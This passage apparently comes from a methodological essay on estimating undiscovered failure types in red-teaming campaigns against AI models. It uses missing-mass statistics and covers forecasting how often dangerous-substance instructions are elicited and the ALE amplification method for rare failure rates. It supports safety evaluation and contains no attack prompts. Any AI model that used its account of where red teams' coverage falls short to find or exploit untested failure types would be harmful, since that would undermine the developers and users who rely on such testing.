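Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure in the campaign belongs to type i, as before, and let qᵢ be the same probability for failures that users meet. The expected share of users' failures whose type is missing from the team's list is

missing mass in use = Σ qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose that an assistant has only two failure types. It reveals private data in role play, and it miscalculates drug doses when someone mixes metric and imperial units. Attackers rarely think of the second, but users run into it all the time:

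| | Share of the campaign's failures | Share of users' failures | Chance that 200 failures miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 99.9% | 50% | practically zero |
| Mixed units | 0.1% | 50% | 82% |

The expected missing mass is 0.001 × 0.82, or 0.08%, in the campaign and 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%, in use. In about four out of five such campaigns, the team sees 200 failures of a single type and estimates a missing mass of zero, but half of the users' failures will be of a type the team has not seen. A type the campaign cannot reach has a pᵢ of zero, so its full share qᵢ stays in the sum however long the team tests.

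*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) derives a formula of this form for the failure rate that remains after testers fix everything they find. It also describes a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that hardly ever occur in use.

A deliberate search can still be the better choice for a short campaign. In one of their examples, a program has 20 failures. One occurs in 1 in 1,000 uses, and a search finds it easily. The other 19 each occur in 1 in 10,000 uses, and a search almost never finds them. After 400 tests, a search leaves a failure rate of 0.226%, while tests that imitate normal use leave 0.250%. The two methods leave the same rate after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the search still leaves 0.19%, while imitating normal use leaves 0.07%.

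A team that wants an estimate for ordinary users could therefore run a version of the randomised arm that draws its attempts from real or realistic user conversations. The estimate holds only while people keep using the system in the same way, but attackers deliberately change their methods. Wu and Hilton warn that an adversary can make very rare inputs much more likely. For attacks, Böhme proposes a more limited claim about the probability that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient tool, finds something the assessor missed.

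### A bound that needs the number of types

The expected missing mass also has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the frequency counts. A type with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to it. Common types contribute little because they have almost certainly turned up, and very rare types contribute little because they are so rare. The contribution is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is still below 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718. For N types, therefore,

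expected missing mass < N/(e·n)

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses this bound to predict software reliability. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) proves that the bound is nearly as tight as possible. Whenever n is larger than N, some set of probabilities gives an expected missing mass of at least 80% of what the bound would be with N − 1 in place of N.

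With 60 failure types and 5,000 attempts, the bound is 60/(2.718 × 5,000), or about 0.44% per attempt, slightly above the Good-Turing estimate of 0.36%. The bound applies to the average missing mass over many campaigns, so a single campaign can exceed it. Berend and Kontorovich quote an inequality that guarantees only that a single campaign's missing mass is within 2.7 percentage points of the average with 95% probability.

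The bound is conservative only if N is at least the true number of types. The 60 comes from Chao's estimate, which is a lower bound. With 100 types the bound would be 0.74%, with 1,000 it would be 7.4%, and above about 13,600 it would exceed 100%. The record gives no upper limit on N, and so no safe value for it. Berend and Kontorovich proved that with infinitely many types, the expected missing mass can shrink arbitrarily slowly. With a fixed list of 24 categories, N is 24 and the bound is 0.18%, but it covers only failures in those categories.

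Even with the right N, the bound applies only while inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Bishop shows how to rescale it when a program runs some parts of its code more often in use than in testing. In one example, a branch runs in 1% of tests but in half of later uses, and the average bound rises about 17-fold. The calculation assumes faults are equally likely in every line of code, and a red team has no comparable guide to where a language model's failures are.

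### Severity and repairs

The formulas give a rude reply and a leaked password the same weight. Frankl and colleagues also leave out severity, but suggest applying their results to each severity class separately. If three of the hypothetical team's 18 singletons are severe, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new severe type is 3/200, or 1.5%.

The team could instead give each singleton a severity score, add up the scores and divide by 200. This estimates how much severity new types add per failure. If 17 singletons score 1 and one scores 100, the result is 0.585, and about 85% of it comes from a single transcript. A record without severe singletons would give an estimate near zero, for the same reason that a record without singletons gives a missing mass of zero. Listing the severe types separately is safer.

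Repairs during the campaign distort the counts in the same way as testers who avoid known types, because a type that the developer fixes at once stays a singleton. Repairs can also introduce new failures, and Bishop notes that these can make the failure rate rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern. The developer should wait until testing ends to make repairs, or the team should start a new count after each one.

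Fixing failure types after the test also changes what the estimates mean. If the developer eliminates the six common types, which caused 139 of the 200 failures, the remaining types account for 61. The chance that the next attempt produces a new type stays at 0.36%, but the chance that the next failure is of a new type rises from 9% to 18/61, or about 30%.

### Estimating the rate of a known failure

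For some failures, the important question is how often they will occur at the scale of a public release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a specified behaviour on any one try. Small probabilities add up, so if 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

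Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in a small test. In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line among the highest scores. They extend this line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

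The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on query sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test and did not study attackers who adapt. Someone must also name the behaviour in advance, so the method can estimate how common a failure type on the team's list will be but can't find one missing from the list.

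Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model fails after safety training has made a known failure rare. ALE has three steps:

1. Amplify. It compares the probabilities that the model gives each token before and after the training, then reverses the change and pushes beyond the original model until failures become common.
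2. Locate. It scans different strengths of amplification, without labelling any outputs, for a strength at which the logarithm of the failure rate should still be rising in a straight line.
3. Estimate. It labels about 1,000 outputs at that strength. The failures among them give the failure rate, and their token probabilities show how fast the rate changes with amplification. ALE then follows the straight line back to the real model.

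In one example, Reichherzer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens safely, and a sample of 2,000 ordinary outputs usually contained no failures. Under amplification, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates down to about one in 100,000.

As a cross-check, ALE reweights the same failures by how likely each would be in the real model. This can go badly wrong when the real model fails in forms that the amplified sample lacks. Six of the tests on longer pieces of code show the pattern. An accurate estimate would have a ratio of 1:

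| Share of real failures whose form appeared under amplification | ALE's main estimate ÷ measured rate | Reweighted estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The missing share in the first column is the missing mass in use from the earlier formula, where the campaign is the amplified outputs and use is the real model's outputs. ALE's main estimate is less sensitive to missing forms because it follows a trend instead of reweighting individual failures, but it was still too low by a factor of about eight in the third test.

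An auditor can't calculate the first column without the direct measurements that ALE is meant to avoid. Error bars don't reveal the problem either, because resampling a batch of failures can't produce a form that the batch lacks. In the first test, the 95% interval for the reweighted estimate ran from 0.8% to 2% of the measured rate. ALE also requires token probabilities from both versions of the model. All the evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code.

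### A model statement

The invented team could report its results as follows, provided that its attempts really were independent:

> Five testers made 5,000 attempts to make version 3.2 of the assistant fail. For each attempt, a program chose an attack method and a request at random from lists written beforehand, and a tester turned them into one English message. The team fixed the number of attempts in advance, and the developer did not change the assistant during testing. The team confirmed 200 failures. Two judges, who did not know which tester had found each failure, sorted them by method and harm into 40 types. Of these, 18 occurred once, eight twice, five three times, three four times, and six between 10 and 42 times. Six of the 18 may belong to common types. If the same testing continued, an estimated 9% of failures would be of types not on this list (95% interval 3% to 15%). This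 is 0.36% of attempts, or about one in 280 (95% interval 0.13% to 0.59%). Without the six doubtful types, the estimates are 6% and 0.24%. The team estimates that this testing could produce at least 60 types (95% interval 46 to 103), or at least 43 without the doubtful six. The interval allows only for chance variation in the estimated minimum, and the data put no upper limit on the number of types. The team did not test other languages, longer conversations, uploaded files or tools, and the judges saw only the assistant's replies. These figures do not measure how often users will meet failures or how serious the undiscovered ones are.

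The intervals for the missing mass use Esty's method. A team that doubts whether its sample is large enough for these intervals can add the distribution-free bound from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which here gives a range of 0% to about 7.5% per attempt.

A misleading statement could use the same data:

> After 5,000 attempts, the team has found 91% of the assistant's failure modes, with 95% confidence. No more than 20 remain, and the chance of a new one is only 0.36%. The developer has fixed all 40, so the assistant is ready for release.

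| Misleading wording | What is wrong | What the model statement does |
|---|---|---|
| "found 91%" | 91% is the share of failures that belong to known types. By Chao's estimate, the team has found at most two thirds of the types. | Gives the share of further failures that would be new |
| "the assistant's failure modes" | The estimates cover only what this testing could produce. | Describes the testing and lists what it left out |
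| "with 95% confidence" | The intervals assume independent attempts and correct sorting. | Gives an interval for each estimate, explains how the team chose its attempts, and reports doubtful types |
| "No more than 20 remain" | Chao's estimate is a minimum, not a maximum. | Says "at least" and states that there is no upper limit |
| "only 0.36%" | The figure has no unit. The chance per failure is 9%. | Gives both figures with their units |
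| "fixed all 40, so the assistant is ready for release" | Repairs to known types do not remove unknown ones, and the campaign did not measure use or severity. | Makes no claim about safety in use |

Even if all 40 repairs worked, the estimated chance of hitting a failure type the team hasn't found would still be 0.36% per attempt. If people sent the assistant a million messages just like the team's attempts, about 3,600 would cause such a failure.
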